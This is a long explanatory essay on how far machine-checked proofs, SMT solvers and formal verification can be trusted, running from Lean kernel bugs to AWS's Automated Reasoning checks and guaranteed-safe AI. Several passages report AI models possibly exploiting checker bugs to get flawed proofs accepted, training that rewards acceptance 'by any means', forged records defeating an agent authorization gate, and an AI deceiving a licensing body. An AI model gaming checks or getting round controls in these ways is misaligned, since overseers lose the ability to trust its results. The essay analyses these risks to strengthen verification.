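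Mathematicians know fairly precisely how much they assume when they rely on Lean's rules. Lean's theory is consistent exactly when ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent together with the axiom that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that Lean and this extended set theory also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. So a mathematician who accepts the extended set theory has no extra reason to doubt what Lean's rules prove about numbers.

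If Lean's theory is consistent and the kernels applied it correctly, a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain polynomial equation has no solution. If it were false, there would be a solution that Lean could confirm by arithmetic, so Lean could prove both the hypothesis and its negation, which is impossible in a consistent theory. This reasoning doesn't work for every theorem. For example, a consistent system can prove that a program halts when it actually runs forever.

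### Wrong answers from solvers

Researchers look for solver bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. They also need some way to recognize a wrong answer. Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su solved this problem in 2020 with a tool called YinYang, which builds formulas whose answers are known in advance. A simple case starts with $x > 3$ and $y < 5$, which can both be true. Let $z$ stand for $x + y$, and replace $x$ with $z - y$:

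$$z - y > 3 \;\land\; y < 5.$$

The values $x = 4$ and $y = 0$ satisfy the original formulas, so $z = 4$ and $y = 0$ satisfy the new one. A solver that returns "unsat" for the new formula is wrong. In four months, formulas built on this principle exposed 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. Twenty-nine were soundness bugs, which make a solver return the wrong verdict.

The same researchers' next tool, OpFuzz, replaced one operator in a formula with another, such as $<$ with $\le$, and looked for disagreements between solvers. In a year of testing, it found 819 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, including 184 soundness bugs. Also in 2020, Muhammad Numair Mansur and colleagues tested seven solvers with a fuzzer called STORM and found 29 critical bugs, in which a solver returned "unsat" for a formula that has a solution. When a solver is used to check arguments, a wrong "unsat"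 is more dangerous than a wrong "sat", because it lets an invalid argument pass rather than rejecting a valid one.

Solvers still have bugs. In 2025 Maolin Sun and colleagues had a language model write generators for test formulas, including ones that use newer solver features. They found 43 confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5, and the developers had fixed 40 of them by the time of their report. The two projects used different methods on different solver versions, so the fall from 819 to 43 doesn't measure how much solvers have improved.

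### Proofs that a small program can check

Users can ask a solver for evidence instead of trusting all of its code. If the answer is "sat", the values the solver gives the variables are often enough, because a simple program can substitute them into the formulas. An "unsat" answer requires a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning that a separate checker can follow.

For linear inequalities, a certificate can be just a list of numbers. Suppose a solver reports that these three have no solution:

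$$2x + 3y \le 12, \qquad x \ge 3, \qquad y \ge 3.$$

It can supply the multipliers 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying the second inequality by 2 gives $2x \ge 6$, and multiplying the third by 3 gives $3y \ge 9$. Together they imply that $2x + 3y$ is at least 15, but the first inequality limits it to 12. The checker only multiplies and adds, however complicated the search for the multipliers was. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution in real numbers. Whole-number problems may need extra steps, since $2x = 1$ has a real solution but no whole-number one.

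Among the major solvers, cvc5 has some of the broadest support for certificates. It can print detailed proofs about equality, linear arithmetic, arrays, strings and fixed-width binary numbers, as well as formulas with "all" and "some". Its coverage of floating-point arithmetic is weaker. veriT and SMTInterpol produce checkable proofs for a narrower range, mainly equality and linear arithmetic. Z3 can also print proofs, but some steps are so large that a checker has to redo part of the reasoning.

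A proof assistant can serve as the checker. Lean-SMT sends a problem from Lean to the solver cvc5 and rebuilds the returned proof in Lean, so a wrong "unsat" leads to a failed proof instead of a false theorem. But certificates can be very large. A solver's proof of a 2016 result about Pythagorean triples was about 200 terabytes.

### Does redundancy solve the problem?

Buzzard, on the Xena Project's blog, finds two views that people hold about Lean too simple. One is that anything with Lean code must be correct. The other, which some people draw from the Collatz episode, is that a Lean check doesn't tell us much, since Lean may have other bugs and AI models may exploit them.

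Paulson (2026), who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle's developers constructed inductive types from a few basic principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Lean's developers avoided this laborious work by building the types into the kernel. Paulson also doubts that independent checkers are worth the memory their proofs require. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and nanoda had just accepted the Collatz disproof too. He concedes that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

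Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes from the search with OpenAI. This answers Paulson's doubt about whether independent checkers ever catch anything, although the examples came from a deliberate search rather than from a false theorem that people had believed. Paulson's point about the size of the kernel still looks partly right. Lean's developers are now simplifying its logic to make kernels easier to write.

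Using several kernels works best when they fail in different ways. If two kernels each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their failures were independent, both would accept only one in a million. Lean4lean's shared bug shows that failures aren't always independent, so we can't simply multiply the rates. An attacker can also look for a proof that exploits a different bug in each kernel, as the Collatz file did. Each additional kernel makes this harder, especially if it was written from scratch. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, now has 36 checkers.

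It therefore matters whether the author of a proof is trying to deceive. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two practitioners, Max and Thomas. Max expects that within a year a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator and go undetected for at least 48 hours despite attention from experienced Lean programmers, because training on Lean rewards models for getting proofs accepted by any means. Thomas agrees that models will probably cheat but expects people to notice sooner, because an exploit has to survive in an exported file that can't run code and that experts can inspect in many ways. The bet also covers proofs of subtly wrong statements, which no kernel would detect.

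### What the bug counts can't measure

A list of known bugs gives no error rate, since it doesn't include the number of proofs checked. The spike in 2026 is probably due more to better searching than to worse software. Fuzzing counts don't give an error rate either. OpFuzz found its 184 soundness bugs by testing artificial formulas for a year, so we can't infer from them how often Z3 would be wrong about Charlie's benefits. For an argument that simple, a mistranslation is much more likely than a solver bug to cause a wrong verdict.

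Rechecking old proofs with a better checker should expose any that depended on a bug the new checker lacks. Con-leche has rechecked all of mathlib, whose theorems earlier versions of the official kernel had accepted, and de Moura reports no proof that failed for this reason. This suggests that kernel bugs very rarely affect ordinary proofs. But mathlib's contributors were trying to prove true theorems and other people reviewed their work, so the result is weak evidence about files designed to exploit a bug.

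## How the truth of premises is handled in practice

Better kernels and solvers do nothing about false premises. As the typing error in Charlie's birth year showed, the formulas can be the same whether a premise is true or false, so somebody has to look outside the logic, at a birth certificate, a rulebook or a machine. In practice people do one or more of four things:

- take the premises from a document and trust the document;
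- have experts approve a set of rules once, then apply it to every case;
- measure how often a premise is wrong and attach that error rate to the result;
- report the premises with the verdict and leave the reader to judge them.

VeriCoT combines the first and last approaches, using a language model to judge whether each premise fits its source. Amazon sells a product based on the second approach.

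### How errors in premises carry over

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false too. The probability of a false conclusion is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false:

$$P(\text{conclusion false}) \le P(\text{premise 1 false}) + \dots + P(\text{premise } n \text{ false}).$$

The philosopher Ernest Adams emphasized this bound in his work on probability logic. Suppose that 1% of the birth years in a benefit office's files are wrong, 2% of the household entries are out of date, and the office is certain of its rules. A solver working from these files then wrongly passes at most 3% of all applicants. The true figure is probably lower, since a birth year that is off by one rarely matters. The bound holds even if the errors aren't independent.

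The bound becomes useless for long arguments, because a hundred premises that are each wrong 1% of the time give a bound of 100%. The error rates must also come from cases similar to those being checked. For example, an office can't use last year's rate of typing errors to estimate how often applicants forge their papers.

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) cites a security test of PPMF, a gate that lets an AI agent use a tool only if the platform's records show that the action was authorized. While the records were intact, the gate stopped every unauthorized action in the test. When attackers could forge 10% of the confirmation records, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, which is within the 10% that the bound allows. The gate's logic was the same in both cases, so the failures came from the forged records.

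### Evidence and rules

Yin sorts checks into six levels, according to where the standard for the check comes from and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The language model's own declaration | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem's text or code | The answer matches the rules |
| L2 | Independent evidence, such as a measurement or a known answer | The proposed answers are correct |
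| L3 | One property that an algorithm can decide | Also that no answer is missing |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, throughout the domain |
| L5 | Any property at all | Impossible, partly because of Rice's theorem |

The step from L2 to L3 is easiest to see in mathematics. In one of Yin's tests, a model gave $a = 2$ for a problem whose solutions are 0 and 2. A program that checked the answer by substituting 2 into the problem accepted it. Computing all the solutions and comparing them with the answer would have shown that 0 was missing.

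Yin argues that a checker can reach only L2 on questions about the open world. No algorithm decides whether a patient has appendicitis, so a checker can only compare a diagnosis with evidence. But it can reach L3 for a written rule. Yin tried this with the Alvarado score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of appendicitis from eight findings. For one fictional patient, some findings were missing, so the program returned a range of 3 to 8 and did not support a language model's confident diagnosis. For another, the range was 7 to 9. Every score in that range counts as high risk, so the missing blood count did not affect the risk category.

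If the findings are right, the program is certain to get the score right, but the patient may still not have appendicitis. The program reached the higher level because calculating a score is easier than diagnosing appendicitis. Similarly, whether someone with Charlie's record qualifies under the rule is an L3 question, but whether the record is right is an L2 question at best, and answering the first doesn't answer the second.

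Yin's levels are more a useful vocabulary than an established measure. When language models classified about 50 verification schemes following Yin's instructions, they agreed well with one another but only moderately with Yin, and no person other than Yin has tried classifying them. Yin doesn't count a second language model as independent evidence about the first, because the two may make the same mistakes. This condition matters a good deal for commercial products.

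### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) language model service Bedrock, test a chatbot's answers against a company's own rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) advertised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) offered a guarantee that responses "adhere to defined business rules and domain knowledge". The second promise is much closer to what a solver can deliver.

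The rules start as a document. An employer, for example, might upload a staff handbook of up to 50,000 characters. Language models extract variables and rules from it, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this one as an example:

$$(\mathrm{isFullTime} \land \mathrm{tenureMonths} > 12) \to \mathrm{eligibleForParentalLeave}$$

Each variable has a plain English description, which AWS considers the biggest factor in whether later translations are correct. If the description of $\mathrm{tenureMonths}$ is only "How long the employee has worked", the system may fail to turn "2 years" into 24. A better description states that the unit is months and tells the translating models to convert years to months.

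People at the customer's company then review the result. AWS generates a "fidelity report" for subject experts who don't read formal logic. The report breaks the handbook into numbered statements, links each rule to the statements behind it, and scores the whole policy's coverage and accuracy from 0 to 1. Before freezing a numbered version for use, the customer can also write test questions and answers and the result each should produce, as AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains.

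Every later step depends on this approval, and some evidence suggests that people are bad at giving it. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to formal rules about who may use which parts of a cloud system. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39% of the time. With a tool that described in words exactly which requests a policy allows, they were right 93% of the time. The study tested access rules rather than staff handbooks, and Vatsa and colleagues built the tool themselves. Still, approval from a reviewer without such a tool is a weak safeguard, and giving reviewers the tool matters more than getting their approval.

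Once the policy is in use, several language models independently translate each question and answer into premises and claims. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations are logically equivalent. If the score reaches a threshold the customer sets, an SMT solver checks the claims against the rules. There are seven possible results.

| Result | Meaning | What AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|
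| VALID | The claims follow from the rules and premises | Show the answer |
| INVALID | The claims contradict the rules | Block or rewrite the answer |
| SATISFIABLE | The claims could be true or false | Ask for the missing facts, or add a caveat |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises or rules contradict one another | Look for the contradiction |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translating models disagreed | Improve the descriptions or ask the user |
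| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeded the system's capacity | Shorten the text or simplify the policy |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text didn't fit any variable | Treat it as a warning |

The first four results match the four combinations of "sat" and "unsat" for a claim and its negation. Giving contradictory premises a separate result is good design because it keeps vacuous validity from appearing as a pass. AWS also sensibly tells customers who get SATISFIABLE to find out what is missing, whereas the insurance system in *ATA* turned down claims in that position.

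### When the policy is wrong or silent

If the employer lengthens the qualifying period and nobody updates the policy, AWS returns VALID for wrong answers, just as the airline's outdated refund rule still passed the solver. AWS also returns the supporting rule, so an auditor could find the mistake later, but only after an employee has received the wrong answer.

A badly formed rule can be easier to notice. If the extraction produces the bare statement that the user is eligible, with no condition, any input that says the user is not eligible comes back as IMPOSSIBLE. A boundary error is harder to notice. If the handbook grants leave "after 12 months or more" and the formula requires more than 12, someone with exactly 12 months falls outside the rule. Both "you are eligible" and "you are not eligible" then come back as SATISFIABLE, because the formula, like Charlie's benefit rule, gives only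 a sufficient condition for eligibility.

The policy may also have no variable for the fact that matters. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is fake, the result may be VALID. The system will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but this helps only if the software of the company that built the chatbot reads that list. The checks return findings but never block anything, and the company decides what to do with the findings.

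These problems didn't come up in the controlled experiments, where the researchers fixed the premises in advance and had an answer key. A company using such a system in production has rules that change, experts who approve formulas they can't read, and users whose statements are only partly covered by the policy. The documentation is good evidence that these problems occur, because a seller has little reason to invent them, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

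### The 99% figure

AWS promised "up to 99% verification accuracy" in its launch publicity in August 2025. The closest published support is *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a 2025 paper by Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the product as an implementation of that paper's approach. Bayless and colleagues ran their own benchmarks and reported over 99% *soundness*, meaning that the system almost never labels an invalid answer valid.

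A soundness figure counts one kind of mistake, and a system can avoid that mistake by abstaining, so the figure needs a pass rate beside it. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 answers follow from the policy and 100 don't. A checker that passes 1% of the bad answers and 30% of the good ones lets through only one error among 271 passes, but it leaves 630 good answers for someone else to handle. Amazon's method of translating several times and comparing the results has the same tradeoff, and AWS says that a higher confidence threshold produces fewer definite findings.

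The figure also doesn't cover out-of-date policies, and it may not hold for a customer whose variable descriptions are worse than Amazon's. Agreement between translating models is weak protection against poor descriptions, because the models' failures, like those of kernels, aren't always independent. If a description is vague, all the models may misread a sentence in the same way and produce a confidence score of 1.0. AWS's two pages on how the checks work give no accuracy figure, so a customer who wants one has to collect real questions, label them by hand and measure accuracy on them.

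### Checking actions

Some systems apply approved rules to what an AI agent does instead of what it writes. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a program that translates an agent's written instructions into Cedar, a formal language for access rules. A conventional program rejects drafts with syntax errors, contradictions or rules that can never apply. A language model then assesses whether the draft means the same as the instructions. Once the rules are in force, a separate engine checks every action the agent attempts against them.

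This removes one of the two translations. If an agent tries to refund 200 dollars to customer 4417, the amount and the customer number are already data, so no model has to extract them from a sentence. The instructions still have to be translated, and another language model judges whether the translation preserves their meaning. The records could also still be false, as the forged confirmations in the PPMF test showed.

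### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Verified software usually follows the fourth practice, in which the premises are stated with the verdict. Anthropic and the company Theorem announced a large example in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). They started from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source libraries, in which small test programs feed each library generated inputs. For 239 of these test programs, across 123 libraries, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

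There are more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so no amount of testing could have established this. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines. The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked them. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude found and fixed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer.

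EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the proofs. Each program runs as a single thread, contains all the code it needs in one file, and has a fixed amount of memory. The RISC-V processor and Linux both behave as their mathematical models do. The proofs don't cover faulty hardware or programs that load other code while running.

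Those premises don't cover most people's computers. Few laptops or servers use RISC-V, and the same library compiled for another processor is a different program, which a compiler bug could break. Most servers and many laptops use the x86 instruction set, which is harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering the whole run of one x86 program under Linux, which Leip believes is the first such proof published. Like Anthropic's project, it is about the compiled program, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

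"Does not crash" is also a weak specification, since a library that always returned the wrong answer and exited normally would satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the signals that automated tools check for. Proving that a library has no such bugs requires a specification of correct behaviour, and for most libraries nobody has written one.

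The same project included a case with a much richer specification, in which Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The match between that description and real Python is a premise, which the researchers tested by running more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one, CPython. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases. This applies the third practice to software, since the proof shows that the interpreter follows the description and the tests estimate how often the description departs from real Python. The error rate was measured on randomly generated programs, which may not resemble the ones that people write.

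Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in its announcement, just as Amazon does in its own. But outsiders can run Rocq on a published proof and read what it assumes, while they can't recheck an accuracy percentage this way. Anthropic is releasing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of some programs it couldn't prove, and has invited people to check them.

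### Where faults remain in verified software

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate several computers over a network and came with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

Researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols, where bugs in such systems often are. Eleven were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, which the proofs assumed worked. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The false premises were therefore concentrated in a small amount of code, and a testing tool aimed at those places could find 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

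Two newer cases also involved bugs outside the proofs. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux, a cryptographic library with verified components, computed wrong results on some ARM processors because of a fault in a small unverified wrapper around a processor instruction. The other bugs, which kirancodes found, were in the verified compression program lean-zip. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by the term.

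AI has also created a gap between programs and their formal models. A language model can read ordinary code, describe it in Lean or a similar language, and prove theorems about the description. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), by two employees of a verification company, discusses a case in which researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that many cloud systems rely on. Claude returned more or less the textbook version of the algorithm that etcd uses. This formal model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's actual code. Across leading AI systems, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real program.

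Tolmach and Klaus have services to sell, but the remedy they suggest takes little work. If the formal model can run, a tester can give it and the real program the same random inputs and compare the outputs. The Python researchers did this. The comparison won't prove that the two are equivalent, but it would have exposed a model that described a different program.

### A model of the world as a premise

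In May 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed extending proofs of this kind to the effects of AI systems on the physical world. The approach in their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that, if the world model is right, the system either meets the specification or has at most a stated probability of violating it.

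The proposal is at its most convincing when the model can be crude. Imagine a warehouse robot that an untrusted AI system steers. Whenever the robot's sensors detect a stationary obstacle within 2 metres, a simple brake takes over. If the robot never exceeds speed $v$, the brake starts within time $\tau$ and slows the robot by at least $a$, the stopping distance is at most

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

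With $v = 2$ metres per second, $\tau = 0.5$ seconds and $a = 4$ metres per second squared, that comes to 1.5 metres, so the robot stops in time. The proof holds whatever route the AI chooses. It requires only three limits that engineers can measure, not a detailed theory of tyres or floors. If oil on the floor reduces $a$ to 1, the distance becomes 3 metres and the robot hits the shelf, although the proof is still valid. But the robot can measure its own braking and slow down when the premise stops being true.

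In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved which instructions from ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, keep two planes apart. They assumed, among other things, that the pilot follows the instructions and the other aircraft holds its course. When they compared the instructions ACAS X actually gives with the proof, they found situations in which those instructions could lead to a collision.

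Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because testing is a poor guide to an AI system that may meet untested situations or behave differently when it matters. With a proof, people audit a world model and a specification instead of having to understand the AI. An untrusted AI can supply the proof because, as in Lean, a checker verifies it.

### Dickson's objection and the replies

Andrew Dickson replied in August 2024, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that the world models can't be obtained. He argued that the dangers people most fear from AI involve biology and human society, where nobody has a model detailed enough to prove strong claims, or the measurements such a model would start from. He also doubted that AI would provide the missing models before the dangers arrived.

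A proof that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful, whatever sequence is ordered, would need a model of what every possible sequence does inside a human body. No such model exists, and nothing in this case corresponds to the robot's three numbers.

One answer is to use a less detailed but more cautious model, as the robot's designers did. The machine could refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list. Its safety would then be easy to prove, with only the premise that the listed sequences are harmless. But a research laboratory wants sequences that nobody has made before, so such a machine would be useless to it. Crude models work when a safe limit still allows useful behaviour, and in biology it often doesn't.

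Another answer is to prove something narrower. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 for hardware that provably operates only under set conditions, such as having a valid licence. A proof that the DNA machine makes nothing without a licensing body's digital signature would be useful and is much more feasible, since it is mostly about software. Safety then depends on the premise that the licensing body makes good decisions, and a clever AI trying to obtain a dangerous sequence might deceive the licensing body more easily than it could bypass the signature check.

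Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI systems to help write the world models, with people auditing them. AI is far better at formal work than it was in 2024, so Dickson's doubts about timing now look weaker. The etcd result is a reason to take Dickson's other doubts seriously. The AI systems had the complete source code of the software they were modelling, and their models still agreed with it less than half the time. Newer systems will presumably do better, and anyone can compare a model of software with the original on a million inputs overnight, but no one can check a model of an epidemic that way.

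Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed to build the necessary tools. Since then, proofs have advanced fastest for software. The RISC-V and x86 models behind the 2026 proofs are world models in a modest sense, because they describe physical processors that were designed to follow a written manual. Anthropic's model covers only one thread at a time and assumes the hardware never malfunctions. Dickson's objection is now somewhat weaker for machines built to be predictable, but almost as strong as before for pathogens or persuasion.

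## Whether a machine-checked proof gives knowledge

Knowing that a conjecture is true requires good grounds for believing it, so a guess that happens to be right isn't knowledge. Mathematicians used to believe a theorem because they had read the proof, or because others had read it and found no mistake. No one has read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, so people who now believe the hypothesis mostly rely on the programs that accepted it. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about how good such grounds are.

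### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a proof is only one step towards confidence in a theorem. A mathematician first explains the proof to colleagues and writes it up if they find it interesting. Referees read it, and other mathematicians then restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in further proofs. Any of these people may notice a mistake, and if none of them does, mathematicians come to believe the theorem. A single reading can miss a mistake. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours suffice for any flat map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later.

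De Millo and colleagues thought that people would never read, borrow from and improve proofs about programs. The verification of a 300-line program might be 20,000 lines long, and a programmer could only take it on faith or ignore it. They also predicted that a verifier would never pass a real-life program, because anything so large and complex contains mistakes.

The replies appeared that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, objected that nobody can settle whether a theorem is correct by holding "a general election". He compared a program that has not been shown to be correct to a conjecture. W. D. Maurer compared verifiers to compilers. People had once objected to compilers too, but programmers had learned to trust them even though nobody reads the machine code they produce.

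Maurer also told a story to counter the view that verifications are too dull to discuss. A colleague couldn't work out why a certain sorting program always stops. The program moves along a list of 100 numbers, swaps two neighbours when they are in the wrong order, and steps back after a swap if it can. Maurer saw the answer while driving away and rushed back to his colleague's office. The answer uses a value equal to twice the number of pairs in the wrong order, minus the current position. A step forward lowers this value by 1. A swap lowers it by 2, and any step back afterwards raises it by 1. The value therefore falls by at least 1 each time but can never go below −99, so the program has to stop.

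Lamport, commenting later on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), credited De Millo and colleagues with excellent observations but thought they had attacked a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held. Their prediction has failed, since seL4 and the 239 programs that Claude verified are real software. Their description of how mathematicians come to believe theorems has held up better, but it doesn't follow that reading a proof gives better grounds for belief than a formal check. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture settled the doubt that remained in 2003, when the referees of Hales's own proof reported, after years of work, that they were 99% certain of it but couldn't check all of its computer calculations.

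*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, concludes that De Millo and colleagues were right that accepting a proof is a social process but wrong about where it would lead. By 2026 mathematicians trusted the kernel and argued about whether the formal statement was the right one.

### Proofs about programs and proofs about machines

The philosopher James Fetzer reached the same verdict on program verification for a different reason. In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms, which are abstract and can be proved correct, from programs that run on physical machines. A proof about the algorithm can't guarantee what the machine will do, because a component may fail or behave unexpectedly. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

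He was answering computer scientists such as Tony Hoare, who had called programming an exact science in which everything a program will do can be deduced from its text. But Hoare had already made an exception for hardware. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012) reproduces a passage in which Hoare described a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

Fetzer's article drew an angry response, which the logician Jon Barwise surveyed the following year in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He thought the better replies made two points. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical description that Fetzer's objection hardly matters, and that rejecting such descriptions would make physical science impossible. John Dobson and Brian Randell blamed both sides, and thought verifiers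 had oversold their work, since a proof rules out only certain kinds of error.

Barwise traced the quarrel to a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification, which is confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. A theorem about a model applies to the real object only as far as the model fits. This is true of all applied mathematics, and models of computers fit better than most because people designed the computers. Barwise worried more about the people and surroundings a system has to deal with, which are much harder to model. Dickson raised the same difficulty about AI and biology 35 years later.

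Fetzer was right that no proof covers the physical machine, but Paulson (2025) points out in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that this is an objection only to people who want to stop testing. The seL4 team still tests its verified kernel, for example to measure its speed and to confirm that its interface is the one they intended. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the claim that verification is impossible, though only by using a worthless specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, any program satisfies it and the proof takes one step.

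Fetzer's point applies to proof checkers too. Lean's kernel runs on a physical computer, so when it accepts a proof, our belief that the computer carried out the check correctly depends partly on experience with computers.

### The argument returns in 2026

DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, returned to the subject in response to OpenAI's release of October 2026. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they call the release industrial pollution and support their case with arguments about specification, regress and utility.

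The argument from specification is about whether a formal definition captures what people mean. Their example is Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces,

$$V - E + F = 2,$$

where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside gives $16 - 24 + 12 = 4$, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler was thinking of solids without holes or cavities, and mathematicians needed another century to define them properly. An AI model that writes its own definitions can go wrong in the same way and then produce a flawless proof of something else.

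This bears directly on whether the claim in ordinary language is true, and audits have found such mistakes. But DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are interesting, and formal provers have verified both.

No program can check entirely on its own that a formal statement $S$ captures an informal question $Q$. It needs a formal version of $Q$ to compare with $S$, and then somebody has to check that version against $Q$. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) calls this the grounding regress and argues that it ends only when a person judges that some formal text means the right thing. Joshua Turner had earlier made much the same point in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, arguing that a verifier can only compare one encoding of a requirement with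 another. The judgement may still be easy, as with the Riemann hypothesis, where it concerns one line and some well-used definitions.

DeMillo and Lipton raise a problem of regress by asking who checks the checker. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which explains that inspecting a program's source code is not enough because the compiler may itself be corrupt. They list what a reader of OpenAI's proofs must trust, including the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. This problem also concerns truth, since a faulty checker can pass a false statement. But the model's reasoning doesn't belong on the list, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of who wrote it. DeMillo and Lipton also blame shared blind spots for nanoda's failure to catch the Collatz "disproof", but nanoda had a different bug, in an out-of-date version. Their worry about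 the software is still reasonable, and verified kernels reduce the risk without removing it.

According to the argument from utility, a machine-checked proof may be useless even if the specification and the checker are both perfect. DeMillo and Lipton argue that people value proofs for the ideas they can take from them, so a proof that nobody can read is useless. They compare having such a proof to knowing the trillionth digit of $\pi$.

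This is about understanding, and as an argument about understanding it is strong. It doesn't touch the theorem's truth, and "useless" is wrong because people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every $x \ge 2657$,

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi},$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is a standard estimate of it. There are about $10^{38}$ primes below $10^{40}$, and this bound puts the estimate's error below $4 \times 10^{20}$. The "if" is no longer needed, so anyone can rely on the bound without having read a line of the Lean proof. DeMillo and Lipton reply in advance that nobody goes through mathematics deleting such conditions, and that conditional theorems are valid either way. True, but a person who needs the bound itself, and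 not the conditional, has gained something.

By the end they are less hostile to formal checks and accept them as one ground for rational inference among several. They also propose, as a test, that a company that thinks its AI has solved an important problem should present one result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the floor. The audience could do a lot to test the definitions and ideas, but it couldn't check 17 million lines, which a kernel does well.

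### Achilles and the Tortoise

There is an older regress that no amount of better software could stop. In 1895 Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagined a conversation about three statements:

- (A) If two things both equal a third, they equal each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle both equal a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal each other.

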